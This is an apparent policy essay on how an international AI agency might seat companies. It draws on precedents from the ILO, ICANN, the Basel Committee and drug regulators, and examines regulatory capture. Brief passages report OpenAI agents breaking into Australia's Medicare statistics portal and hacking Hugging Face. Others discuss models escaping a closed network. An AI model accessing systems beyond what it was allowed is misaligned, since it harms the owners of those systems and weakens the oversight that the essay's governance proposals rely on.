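The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but five nuclear-armed states offered to accept some voluntarily. During the treaty negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and might expose commercial secrets, while their American competitors would be exempt. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA too, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China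 later made narrower ones.

These offers are voluntary, and each state decides which facilities are eligible. The IAEA inspects only a few of these facilities, mainly because it has little money and little reason to look for secret weapons production in a country that already has nuclear weapons. The offers were still useful because they reassured other countries that inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

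In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind chatbots in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. They accepted the Act a few months later, and the European Commission now has powers over Mistral. France got lighter duties for smaller models, the rules also covered Mistral's much larger American competitors, and Mistral depended on the European market anyway.

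| | Why governments agreed | What they kept out of reach | Obstacle to copying it for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Companies risked losing exports | Samples and some research data | The United States would not lose a market by staying out |
| Civilian nuclear plants | Other countries demanded equal treatment | Military facilities | One model can have civilian and military uses |
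| General-purpose AI in the EU | Foreign competitors faced the same rules | Military and national security uses | No similar authority covers both the United States and China |

A voluntary offer would probably be the easiest of these to adapt. The United States and China could each list the data centers and commercial models that an agency may check, and leave out whatever they consider military. The offer would not help much if a government left out its most capable model, but it could still cover the containment of commercial models during internal tests, where the two governments' interests overlap. Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that people in most countries do not want AI to go rogue or make biological weapons easier to build.

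Both governments would have to get something in return for accepting inspections. In earlier cases, American chemical companies wanted to keep their export markets, and President Johnson wanted other countries to join a treaty that would stop them from building nuclear weapons. If customers abroad began to insist on independent checks, OpenAI and Anthropic might themselves ask Washington for inspections.

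## Observer, adviser or voting member: the seats open to companies

If OpenAI and Anthropic ever asked Washington to accept international inspections, they would probably also want a say in what the inspectors check. Companies already take part in several international organizations. In some they can only listen and comment, but in a few they help make decisions.

### From observer to voting member

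A company can take part in an international organization in at least five ways:

- **Observer.** It may attend meetings and usually speak, but it cannot vote.
- **Adviser.** It supplies evidence or technical help, either to the organization itself or to a government's delegation.
- **Expert.** One of its employees serves as an individual and does not represent the company. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer worked on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI in this way, according to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024).
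- **Non-voting member.** It pays a fee and in return may work in technical committees and propose wording, but governments make the most important decisions.
- **Voting member.** Its vote counts towards the result.

These roles overlap in practice. A company employee who serves as an expert in a personal capacity is still paid by the company, and an adviser who drafts a standard may influence it more than a delegate who votes on the final version.

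A company can hold its own seat or share one through an industry association. A developer with its own seat speaks for itself, and other members can later hold it to what it said. An association has to find a position that all its members can accept, which may be that of the most reluctant one. Frontier developers already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. If the Forum held one seat on an agency's board, the four founders would have to settle their differences before each vote, whereas separate seats would give them four votes.

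### Tripartism at the International Labour Organization

Business representatives have voted in the International Labour Organization (ILO) since 1919. The ILO sets labor standards and has 187 member states. Governments, employers and workers all take part in its decisions, a system known as tripartism.

Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), each state sends four delegates to a yearly conference, two for the government, one for the country's employers and one for its workers. The government nominates all four, but it has to choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the most representative organizations on each side, if such organizations exist. Each delegate votes individually, so the French employers' delegate can vote against the French government.

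Employers therefore have a quarter of the votes. The conference adopts a new convention by two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 187 states sent full delegations and everyone voted, there would be 748 votes, and a convention would need 499. Governments and workers would have 561, enough to adopt it even if every employer voted against it. To block it, the employers would have to win over 63 other delegates, equal to about one in six government delegates.

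The Constitution also denies a vote to an employers' delegate if the state has not nominated a workers' delegate, and vice versa. The delegate may still sit and speak at the conference.

Between conferences, a Governing Body of 56 members sets the agenda and oversees the ILO's supervision of its member states. It has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. The employers' delegates at the conference elect the employers, and the workers' delegates elect the workers. Ten of the government seats go to the states "of chief industrial importance". The original Governing Body had the same proportions, with twelve government members, six employers and six workers, according to the 1919 text in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation*.

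Employers help to write the conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), but the ILO is a state-mediated system because its conventions bind only the states that ratify them. Even a unanimous vote for a convention places no duty on a company.

Employers and workers can still agree on rules for a technology industry. On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted a convention on platform work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The convention covers pay, safety and the use of algorithms to manage workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). At most 44 employers' delegates opposed it or abstained, though others may have stayed away.

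### The dispute over the right to strike

Employers have also used their position in the ILO to stop part of its work. They did so in a dispute over Convention No. 87 of 1948, which protects the freedom to form unions and employers' organizations but does not mention strikes.

The ILO supervises its conventions in two stages. A Committee of Experts, whose 20 members serve as individuals, reads governments' reports and comments on violations. At the yearly conference, the Committee on Standards, made up of government, employer and worker delegates, then selects some of these cases and discusses them. By 1992 the experts had concluded that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), employers had been challenging both that interpretation and the experts' authority to make it since 1989.

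In 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case that involved the right to strike. They and the workers could not agree on a list of cases, so the Committee on Standards examined none that year. The employers could block the list without a majority because it required both groups' agreement. The committee has discussed cases again since then, but it has left the right to strike out of its conclusions on individual countries.

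In 2013 the employers argued that the ILO's Constitution gives the power to interpret conventions to the International Court of Justice, not to the experts. Ten years later the workers asked for the question of the right to strike to go to that court. The employers opposed them and wanted the ILO's own conference to negotiate a new standard on strikes instead. This was reasonable, because a negotiated standard could have both established the right and defined its limits.

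The ILO's Governing Body voted on 10 November 2023 to refer the dispute on the right to strike to the International Court of Justice, by 33 votes to 21 with two abstentions, according to the ILO's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023). If all 14 workers voted for the referral and all 14 employers against, the governments decided the matter by 19 votes to 7. The next day the Governing Body declined to put a new standard on the conference's 2024 agenda, according to Tribune Online's *ILO refers dispute on right to strike to International Court of Justice*. The International Organisation of Employers complained in *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* that a "forced vote" had undermined the conference.

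The International Court of Justice invited the federation and five other employers', workers' and cooperative organizations to take part because of the ILO's tripartite structure. At the hearings in October 2025, Roberto Suárez Santos argued for the employers that national rules on strikes differ too much for judges to read an abstract right into the Convention. Harold Koh, for the International Trade Union Confederation, warned that if the judges did not, employers would challenge the right country by country, starting in those with compliant courts. The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike* reported both arguments.

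On 21 May 2026 the Court ruled by ten votes to four that the Convention protects the right to strike. It did not decide what the right includes or when a government may restrict it (Mishra, 2026, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*). Judge Peter Tomka dissented because he thought the majority had stretched the Convention beyond what states had agreed to (Orlando Advocate, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*).

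The opinion is not binding, and the United States is not among the 158 countries that have ratified the Convention, as the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations’ top court says right to strike is protected* (2026) noted. The Governing Body was due in November to consider what to do next. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) called the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion.

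Employers never had enough votes to stop the ILO's supervision, but they could stop it for a year because a committee made its decisions by consensus. If an AI agency's founders gave developers a quarter of the votes, they would also have to prevent developers from blocking an inspection by refusing to approve the agenda. The founders could let the agency's staff choose which developers to inspect, or have the board choose by majority vote.

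The Court's treatment of the Convention's drafting history should worry developers. Some participants asked the Court to give that history extra weight because it recorded the discussions among governments, employers and workers. The Court refused and applied the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties. Decades after a developer helped to negotiate an AI treaty, judges could therefore read it differently from the people who drafted it.

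### Who would sit opposite the developers?

Every country has employers and workers, both groups have organizations, and they want different things from many labor rules. An agency for frontier AI would have trouble filling either group's seat.

Most countries have no frontier developer. Norway, for example, could nominate a company that uses AI, such as a hospital group, but a company that buys a model may want stricter tests than the one that built it. Norway could also nominate the local subsidiary of an American developer. If many countries did that, a handful of American companies would fill most of the industry seats.

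State-owned developers would raise another problem, which the ILO has faced. After the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, Western employers objected that the factory managers it sent as employers' delegates were really government officials. Developers could object to a delegate from Humain on the same grounds, since its chairman is the Saudi prime minister.

The seat opposite the developers has several possible occupants:

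| Possible counterpart | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own employees | Direct knowledge of how companies test and contain models | Many own shares in their employer or have signed confidentiality agreements |
| Trade unions | Elected leaders and long experience of negotiation | Their members' main concern is likely to be jobs |
| Business customers | Knowledge of how models fail in use | They want cheap and capable models as well as safe ones |
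| Civil society groups | Attention to people who never chose to use AI | Nobody elected them |

None of these groups is as close a counterpart to the developers as workers are to employers. The people most exposed to a dangerous model may have no relationship with the company that developed it. Australians who rely on Medicare were not dealing with OpenAI when its agent broke into the scheme's statistics portal. No organization exists to represent everyone an AI agent might harm. Governments claim to represent these people, but a government may also want its own developers to succeed.

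Trager and colleagues leave industry off the board of their proposed International AI Organization. The board would have representatives of states with and without frontier AI, and people from the technical and civil society communities that work on AI governance. They want industry to take part earlier, in the discussions that produce the standards. The proposal's wording does not obviously exclude a company's engineer from a technical seat, so the founders would have to specify whether one could serve.

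If the founders gave developers a vote, they could copy the ILO's rule on missing delegates, so that a developer's delegate could vote only if the opposing seat was filled. This would stop companies from voting alone, but it would also give them a reason to support a friendly candidate for that seat. The selection process would therefore need to be independent, as it is when a tribunal appoints judges.

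### Four other ways to seat companies

Other organizations give companies anything from a place among the decision-makers to a chair at the side of the room:

| | Who votes | Who can block a decision | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN (internet domain names) | 16 directors, one of whom domain-name companies choose directly | Several groups acting together can reject budgets and some other decisions | Governments can stop advising, but a company that ends its contract loses its domain |
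| Global Fund (grants against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria) | 20 board members, including one for companies and one for foundations | Four of the ten members in either of its two voting groups | Donors can stop giving |
| Kimberley Process (rough diamonds) | Governments, by consensus | In practice, any participating government | Governments can leave, but they lose legal trade with the others |
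| International Telecommunication Union (radio and telecoms) | Member states | Enough states to deny a majority | States and companies, after giving notice |

**ICANN**, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, reverses the usual arrangement because governments mainly advise it. It is a California nonprofit that manages the internet's system of names. The governments' committee has a non-voting representative on the board. The board can reject the committee's consensus advice only with a 60 percent majority, and must then look for a compromise.

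In 2012 Amazon applied to ICANN to run internet addresses ending in ".amazon". Brazil and Peru objected because Amazon is also the name of a region. ICANN's committee of governments advised it to refuse in 2013, and it did so in 2014. Amazon challenged the decision, and in 2017 an independent panel held that ICANN's board should have judged the governments' reasons for itself instead of deferring to them. The board let the application proceed in 2019, and Amazon got the name. A company prevailed over the joint advice of governments, which would be very unusual in an organization that states control. For AI, the same outcome would be an alarming precedent if governments had advised keeping a dangerous model off the market.

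Companies share decisions with governments on the board of the Global Fund, a Geneva foundation that finances health programs, but they have little power to block anything alone. The board has ten votes for donors and ten for those who receive or use the money. The donors' group includes one seat for private companies and one for private foundations. The recipients' group includes seats for charities and for people affected by the diseases the Fund fights. When members cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of each group. If everyone votes, that means seven votes out of ten, so the company and foundation members would need two donor governments to join them to block a decision.

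In November 2011 the board cancelled a round of grants because donors had provided less money than it expected. Four members of the recipients' group could have voted the cancellation down, but they could not have made the donors pay. If an AI agency depended on developers for funds or computing power, votes on its board could not make them contribute either. A developer with one vote in twenty could have far more influence than that vote gave it if the agency's laboratory ran on the developer's chips.

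Under the **Kimberley Process**, governments certify that rough diamonds do not finance rebel movements. The industry's World Diamond Council and a coalition of civil society groups are observers. They join working groups and inspection visits but have no part in the final decision. In 2019 the Council and the coalition both wanted the definition of conflict diamonds to cover more kinds of violence, but the governments failed to agree on a change.

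Excluding companies from the vote does not always make an organization's rules stronger. The diamond industry wanted a stricter rule than some governments did, probably because abuses damage its product's reputation. An AI developer might also support strict rules, for example to stop a careless rival from causing an accident that scares away every developer's customers.

The **International Telecommunication Union** (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunications standards. It admits companies as sector members, which pay a fee and work in its technical groups. For purely technical standards, companies and governments review a draft together, and it can take effect after four weeks if nobody raises a substantive objection. Governments make the final decision on standards that affect regulation, and only they vote on treaties.

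A company without a vote can still get much of what it wants if its government agrees with it. At a conference in Dubai in December 2012, 89 of the 144 eligible governments signed a revised telecommunications treaty. The United States and many of its allies refused, partly because they feared more government control of the internet. Google had campaigned publicly against the treaty but had no vote. Company employees did sit on the American delegation, and the American refusal meant that the treaty did not bind the home state of most large internet companies.

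### Should developers have a vote?

Supporters of giving companies a vote can point to developers' technical knowledge. Few officials have trained a frontier model, and without that experience they might write a useless rule that requires a test nobody can perform. Microsoft similarly argues that industry should contribute to standards because private companies are pioneering the technology. But a board can hear a company's evidence without giving it a vote, just as the ILO's conference can appoint technical experts to its committees without voting rights.

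Supporters of voting seats can reply that companies send better people, and speak more frankly, when they share responsibility for the result. The Kimberley Process also suggests that governments can ignore observers who give good advice. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons whenever it rejects developers' advice could partly address this. But giving companies seats could not make them reveal inconvenient facts, so the agency would need to impose a duty to report.

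Companies might also comply more readily with rules they helped to adopt, though the ILO's history gives only limited support for this. Its employers had a vote throughout, yet they disputed the right to strike for more than three decades. They could fairly say that they had never voted for such a right and that the ILO's experts had added it by interpretation. But any regulator has to interpret its rules, and an AI agency would have to do so often because the technology changes quickly. American chemical companies, by contrast, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention after advising its negotiators, without having a vote.

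Involving developers could also help an agency set standards quickly, but probably only on uncontroversial questions. The ITU, where companies and governments work on standards together, has a four-week approval procedure, which is fast because members use it for uncontroversial technical questions. The ILO's dispute over the right to strike, which divided industry from workers, took 14 years to get from the breakdown of 2012 to a court's opinion. A limit on training runs could cost a developer billions of dollars, so it would probably resemble the right to strike more than a technical specification.

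The plainest objection to a vote is that developers would decide their own limits. Vogt and Mehta write in *Breathing New Life Into Organized Labor* that employers at the ILO deeply oppose new standards that would hold companies responsible for labor conditions in their supply chains, and want governments to improve their labor inspectorates instead. The article takes the workers' side, and better inspectorates might help. But developers could use the same argument against an AI agency, insisting that governments enforce existing laws before anyone writes new ones.

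Defenders of a company vote can answer that governments also vote on their own limits. The United Arab Emirates would presumably have a vote in an agency that regulated the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to one of its emirates. The United States would vote on rules for models its armed forces use. The comparison is partly fair, but a government that votes for a treaty rule can then ratify it and become responsible for carrying it out. Under state-mediated regulation, a developer would vote on duties it did not owe to the agency.

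If the agency could fine a developer directly, the developer would certainly have a better claim to a hearing and access to a court. But that would not necessarily strengthen its case for a vote, since companies do not normally vote in the bodies that penalize them. The European Commission, for example, can fine OpenAI for breaking the AI Act, but OpenAI has no seat in the Commission.

Because the few frontier developers are based in a small number of countries, giving each developer a vote would also in effect give those countries extra votes. On a board of 24 governments and six developers that decides by a two-thirds majority, eleven members could block a decision. The six developers would need only five governments to join them, most likely their home states. If only the 24 governments voted, blocking a decision would take nine votes, so the same five governments could not do it alone.

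A single seat for an industry association would mostly avoid this. On a board of 24 governments and one association, blocking a decision would still take nine votes, and an association voting with five governments would have only six. The association might find it hard to speak for both Chinese and American companies, and smaller developers would suspect it of favoring the largest ones. How much dominant companies have shaped standards in practice is a separate question, as is whether separate voting chambers or conflict-of-interest rules could restrain them.

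Giving companies a vote would also leave out many of the people the rules are supposed to protect. The agency could add seats for them, as the Global Fund did for people affected by AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. That works better for a disease than for frontier AI, because the people affected are easier to identify. The agency might still be able to seat groups that are particularly exposed, such as hospitals and power grid operators, whose networks an escaped AI agent could damage.

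Developers could vote on some technical questions without voting on thresholds, inspections or penalties, but some technical choices also determine whom the agency regulates. Suppose the agency applies extra rules to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ for its main training run and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to generate training data. The rules apply if the counting method includes both, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, but not if it includes only the main run. Governments should therefore be able to take such questions back from a technical committee and decide them, as they can at the ITU.

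## How dominant firms have shaped international standards

A company with no vote on a counting rule or a safety test can still shape it by supplying the data, drafting the wording or winning over the regulator's staff. Large banks and drug companies have influenced international standards in all these ways, and researchers have traced some of the decisions step by step.

### What counts as capture

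Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Much of what companies tell regulators does not fit this description.

Suppose an AI agency proposes a test of whether a model can break out of a closed network. If a developer shows that the test gives a different result every time, and the agency fixes it, the developer has shared its expertise. Another developer might argue at a public hearing that the test costs too much. If the agency hears other views before choosing a cheaper version, that developer has had legitimate influence, even though it wanted to save money. The agency would probably be captured if it abandoned a working test because developers had supplied all the evidence and withheld unfavorable results.

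To establish capture, a researcher needs evidence of three things:

1. A measure of the public interest that does not depend on the researcher's own politics, such as the regulator's legal mandate or the goals it announced before the lobbying began.
2. A final rule that falls short of that measure and benefits the industry.
3. A causal link between the industry's actions and the shortfall. For example, regulators might have reversed their position after a lobbying campaign, although the evidence still supported the old one.

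Causation is usually the hardest part of capture to prove, because regulators also change their minds for good reasons. A government may even favor an industry without being lobbied, because it wants jobs or exports. This is not capture, though it can harm the public just as much.

### Banks and their own risk models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors. It sets standards for capital, the money (mostly shareholders') that absorbs a bank's losses. The standards bind banks only after the committee's members adopt them in national law. Banks often want less capital than regulators do, because borrowing is cheaper than raising money from shareholders.

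The committee's first accord, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A €100 million loan to a company required €8 million of capital. Loans to all companies had the same weight, so a bank could switch to riskier borrowers, who pay more interest, without holding more capital.

In 1998 the committee set out to replace this accord. It wanted to keep the overall level of capital at least as high, make competition between banks more equal, and cover more kinds of risk. The new accord, Basel II, came out in 2004 and let large banks with approved models make their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default and how much the bank would lose if they did. A formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand.

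A bank gained from making its own estimate of default risk low, because a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed. With typical values for the other inputs, a bank that estimated a 1 percent yearly chance of default needed about €74 million of capital for €1 billion of company loans. With an estimate of 0.5 percent, it needed about €56 million.

Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, argues that large banks captured the committee. He used process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision from documents, interviews and press reports to see who asked for what, and when. For the banks' own models, he found this sequence:

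- **November 1997.** The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for major American and European banks, pressed for greater recognition of banks' own models.
- **1998.** Bank of England economists found "significant hurdles" to using them. Two Federal Reserve economists found large American banks' rating systems less advanced than people had assumed.
- **1999.** The committee's first draft gave the idea only a few paragraphs.
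- **Mid-2000.** After more lobbying, every member of the committee supported it.
- **2001.** The second draft set it out in detail. An association of small American banks got involved only at about this point, and one of its officials recalled that the approach was "already set in stone".

In a 2006 study, the committee estimated that capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7 percent for banks using the most advanced models and rise by 1.7 percent for banks using the standard method. Basel II therefore missed the goals of maintaining capital and making competition more equal. The industry also won concessions on securities backed by pools of loans. For the safest of these, the risk weight for large banks fell from 20 percent in the first draft to 7 percent in the final text. A large bank holding €100 million of these securities needed €0.56 million of capital instead of €1.6 million.

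Lall explains the outcome mainly by timing. The IIF was well informed because of its personal ties to the committee, including a former committee chairman who had helped found the IIF. By the time small banks and developing countries objected, regulators and large banks had already invested too much in the models to abandon them.

The committee also had its own reasons to want models, since the old risk categories were crude, and this weakens the account. Young, who studied the same negotiations, found the banks' influence more limited. In his thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), he examined lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. He combined process tracing with statistical regression and a method for identifying combinations of conditions that lead to success.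 He found that no single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed, and that conflict between companies strongly affected the result.

*Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) draws on archives and interviews with participants. It concludes that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision but did not always get what they wanted, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter.

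Lall and Young disagree partly because they set different standards for capture. Lall adopts a definition by the political scientists Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods, under which an industry has "de facto control" of its regulators and uses it to enrich itself at society's expense. His evidence on the banks' own models meets this definition fairly well, especially because the committee changed course despite warnings from central bank economists. But winning on several important provisions does not prove that banks controlled the whole accord, and Young's findings suggest that they did not.

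After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee wrote stricter rules, known as Basel III. The IIF warned in 2010 that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut economic output by 3.1 percent by 2015. The committee and the Financial Stability Board estimated the loss at 0.38 percent over five years. Lall regards Basel III as a second failure because banks got several provisions weakened or delayed. However, the minimum for the best-quality capital rose from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, which is hard to explain if the banks were in control.

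The committee has since partly reversed this decision, although Lall thought early decisions were almost impossible to reverse. The final Basel III package, agreed in 2017, limits some of the estimates that banks can use and bans their own models for certain risks, as JD Supra explained. It also sets a floor, so if the standard method requires €100 million, a bank's own models cannot reduce that below €72.5 million, according to Risk.net's *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*.

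Adoption has been slow. The rules were due in January 2023, but in October 2025 the market risk rules were in force in only about 40 percent of the 27 member jurisdictions, according to the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee. MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026) reported that by March 2026 about 75 percent of members had adopted the outstanding reforms or were about to.

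The United States is still finishing its version. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* expects the American package to lower core capital requirements for the largest banks by 4.8 percent. It also leaves out the floor for market risks that banks measure with their own models. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official in charge of supervision, told Congress that the rules would be complete soon, according to Yeni Akit's *Fed'den küresel dev bankalara sermaye kıskacı! Basel III için geri sayım başladı!*

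### Drug companies and safety tests

Drug companies had a formal role that the banks lacked. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, the United States and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for testing new medicines. For its first 25 years, regulators and industry had equal numbers of votes on those standards. The international drug industry federation housed the secretariat and at first paid for it, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018).

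John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in *Trading risks for markets* that harmonization weakened safety testing. One example is the length of tests that give animals a drug for months to detect slow poisoning. Drawing on Abraham and Reed's research, Wiktorowicz and colleagues list two jurisdictions that cut the required length from 12 or 18 months to six. Most harm may appear in the first six months, so critics need to show that the longer tests found dangers that the shorter ones miss.

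A later study of how drugs are tested for cancer risk comes closer to showing this. For decades, regulators had required companies to test new drugs on both rats and mice for most of the animals' lives. At the ICH, the industry and European regulators wanted to drop the mouse test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused, and in 1997 the two sides compromised on a six-month test in genetically engineered mice, though nobody had checked whether it could reliably detect substances that cause cancer.

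*Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012), based on documents and interviews with 53 people, reports that 30 companies, mostly drug firms, provided the core funding for a $35 million program to check the new tests. All nine members of the program's steering committee came from industry. The program tried the tests on 21 substances, only six of which cause cancer in humans.

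| Result for the six human carcinogens | Number of tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 17 | 53 percent |
| Missed | 9 | 28 percent |
| Unclear | 6 | 19 percent |

The tests did much better on harmless substances, which mattered commercially because a false alarm can keep a profitable drug off the market. European regulators and the FDA accepted the industry's favorable interpretation. By the mid-2000s, the most common new test had given a negative result for 16 of 17 drugs submitted to the FDA, including many that had caused tumors in rats. Regulators then asked for 25 animals in each group instead of 15.

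Abraham and Ballinger rejected the rival explanation that regulators and companies were simply learning together, because regulators already had good reason to doubt the tests when the program ended, yet let companies keep control. The regulators also had a legal mandate to protect public health, which gives a clear measure of the public interest. There is therefore a strong case that industry captured the regulators, at least for a time, but the study does not establish how many patients, if any, got cancer as a result.

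Defenders of the ICH reply that common standards save time and money and reduce animal testing. Hiroshi Onodera of Japan's drug regulator made this case in *Regulatory science*, pointing out that different national requirements can delay new medicines. Japanese patients once waited an average of three years longer than Europeans or Americans for a new medicine, a drug company executive told The Medicine Maker. Companies can now submit the same basic dossier in Japan, Europe and the United States.

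These benefits are real but do not justify every change. Abraham (2004), in *Pharmaceuticals, the state and the global harmonisation process*, disputes regulators' claim that harmonization preserved safety standards. The three regions already had the same cancer-testing requirements by the late 1970s, so dropping the long mouse test removed no differences between them.

The ICH has since reduced the industry's formal power. Since 2012 only regulators may chair its committees. In 2015 it replaced industry funding with membership fees and gave regulators the final decision if members cannot reach consensus. Industry experts still help draft standards, and companies comment on a draft before the wider group of regulators does (Wiktorowicz and colleagues).

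A newer guideline reduced cancer testing further by letting companies skip the two-year rat study in some cases, according to Citeline's *ICH Finalizes Guide To Cutting Down On Rat Carcinogenicity Studies*. This time, regulators helped evaluate whether experts could predict the results of rat studies in advance, and published a report, *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (2024). Both changes saved companies money, but there is less reason to call the later one capture because regulators helped produce the evidence.

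### AI developers' influence so far

There is much less research on AI lobbying. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three co-authors published interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews are useful evidence of how companies try to influence policy, but they record experts' opinions, whereas Lall traced particular decisions.

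In Europe, a company that follows official technical standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that just over half the members of the committee drafting these standards worked for companies or consultancies. This suggests that companies have a lot of access, but a critic would also have to identify a standard that their participation weakened.

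OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act itself had mixed results. In 2023 TIME reported that the company had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The final Act does not treat them that way, but it gives developers of general-purpose models separate duties that were not in the first draft.

In the United States, OpenAI has not donated to candidates or to super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on elections, according to OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has personally supported the super PAC Leading the Future, which has campaigned against a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI supports that law and says it does not direct the group. Outsiders could easily confuse the company with the super PAC, and public statements alone don't show what either tells legislators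 in private.

None of this meets the three requirements for capture. Researchers have documented companies' access and lobbying, but they have not yet traced a weakened AI safety standard to a company's actions as convincingly as they have in banking or medicine.

### The developers' calls for an international body

In 2026 leading developers asked for international limits on their own industry. On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organization should ultimately coordinate leading AI efforts. One of its goals would be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

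A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* treated both statements as calls for an international watchdog, though the Anthropic statement it quotes is about a slowdown, not a new organization.

In July OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, another OpenAI executive, had already said China should be a member. In September Mitchell's *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (2026) reported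 that Pachocki, the scientist, wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety thresholds.

One explanation is that the developers are sincerely worried. Semafor reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and his counterpart at Google DeepMind both said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals while the danger remains. Only an outside authority could then give each company what it wants. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and Pachocki, also asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so a slowdown could cost some of them money.

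The other explanation is that the developers want rules that favor them. Suppose complying with the agency's rules costs $50 million a year. That would be 0.125 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion, and 50 percent for a start-up that earns $100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic also made their calls while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for responsibility is valuable. Under Altman's proposal, countries that followed the rules would get access to AI technology, much of it presumably from American companies such as OpenAI.

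A slowdown could also lock in the current ranking of developers, depending on its terms. A leading developer might have trained a model with 9 × 10²⁶ operations while a challenger has reached 10²⁶. If the agency bans new training runs above 10²⁶, the leader can keep selling a model trained with nine times as many operations as the challenger may use. A limit of 10²⁷ would instead let the challenger scale up its training runs tenfold and the leader by only about 11 percent.

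The companies' plans for American law offer some clues. In a commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that government evaluators would test each model but could not block its release. If they missed a deadline, the developer could release the model. The blueprint would also replace state AI laws, possibly before the new federal system was working. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release.

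OpenAI's position has since changed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for international standards on when development should slow or stop. He wanted safety duties to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not to start-ups, and endorsed some California bills that OpenAI had not previously supported. Albergotti (2026) noted in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that by August OpenAI had also slowed some of its frontier work for safety reasons.

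| What to look at | A developer worried about safety | A developer seeking an advantage | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own models | Slows down at its own expense | Asks others to slow down and carries on | OpenAI slowed down, but after its agents had hacked Hugging Face |
| Power to stop a release | Accepts it for its own models | Prefers advice it can ignore | Anthropic's plan includes it, OpenAI's blueprint does not |
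| Small developers | Exempts those far from the frontier | Wants costly duties for everyone | OpenAI wants to exempt them |
| Its rank among developers | Supports the same limits whether it is ahead or behind | Supports limits only while it is ahead | Too early to tell |

None of this evidence is decisive. A strict plan like Anthropic's could favor large companies, because a challenger would have to pass the same expensive tests before earning much money. OpenAI's exemption for small developers would protect start-ups only until they approached the frontier. What each company asks for when officials draft the details would be the strongest evidence. It would be hard to accuse a leading developer of protecting its position if it supported withdrawing its own models above a new limit, or supported a limit that let rivals catch up.

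A company can also be both sincere and self-interested, and a rule that benefits it may still be good for the public. SiliconANGLE reported that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution wanted the G7 governments to accept the industry's offer to help set standards, but only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. This approach is sensible because it does not depend on knowing the companies' motives.

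### Lobbying one agency or many regulators

A single agency gives companies a strong reason to try to influence it, because weakening its rule weakens the rule everywhere. With many national regulators, companies have to influence each one separately, but they also have more chances to find one that will give in.

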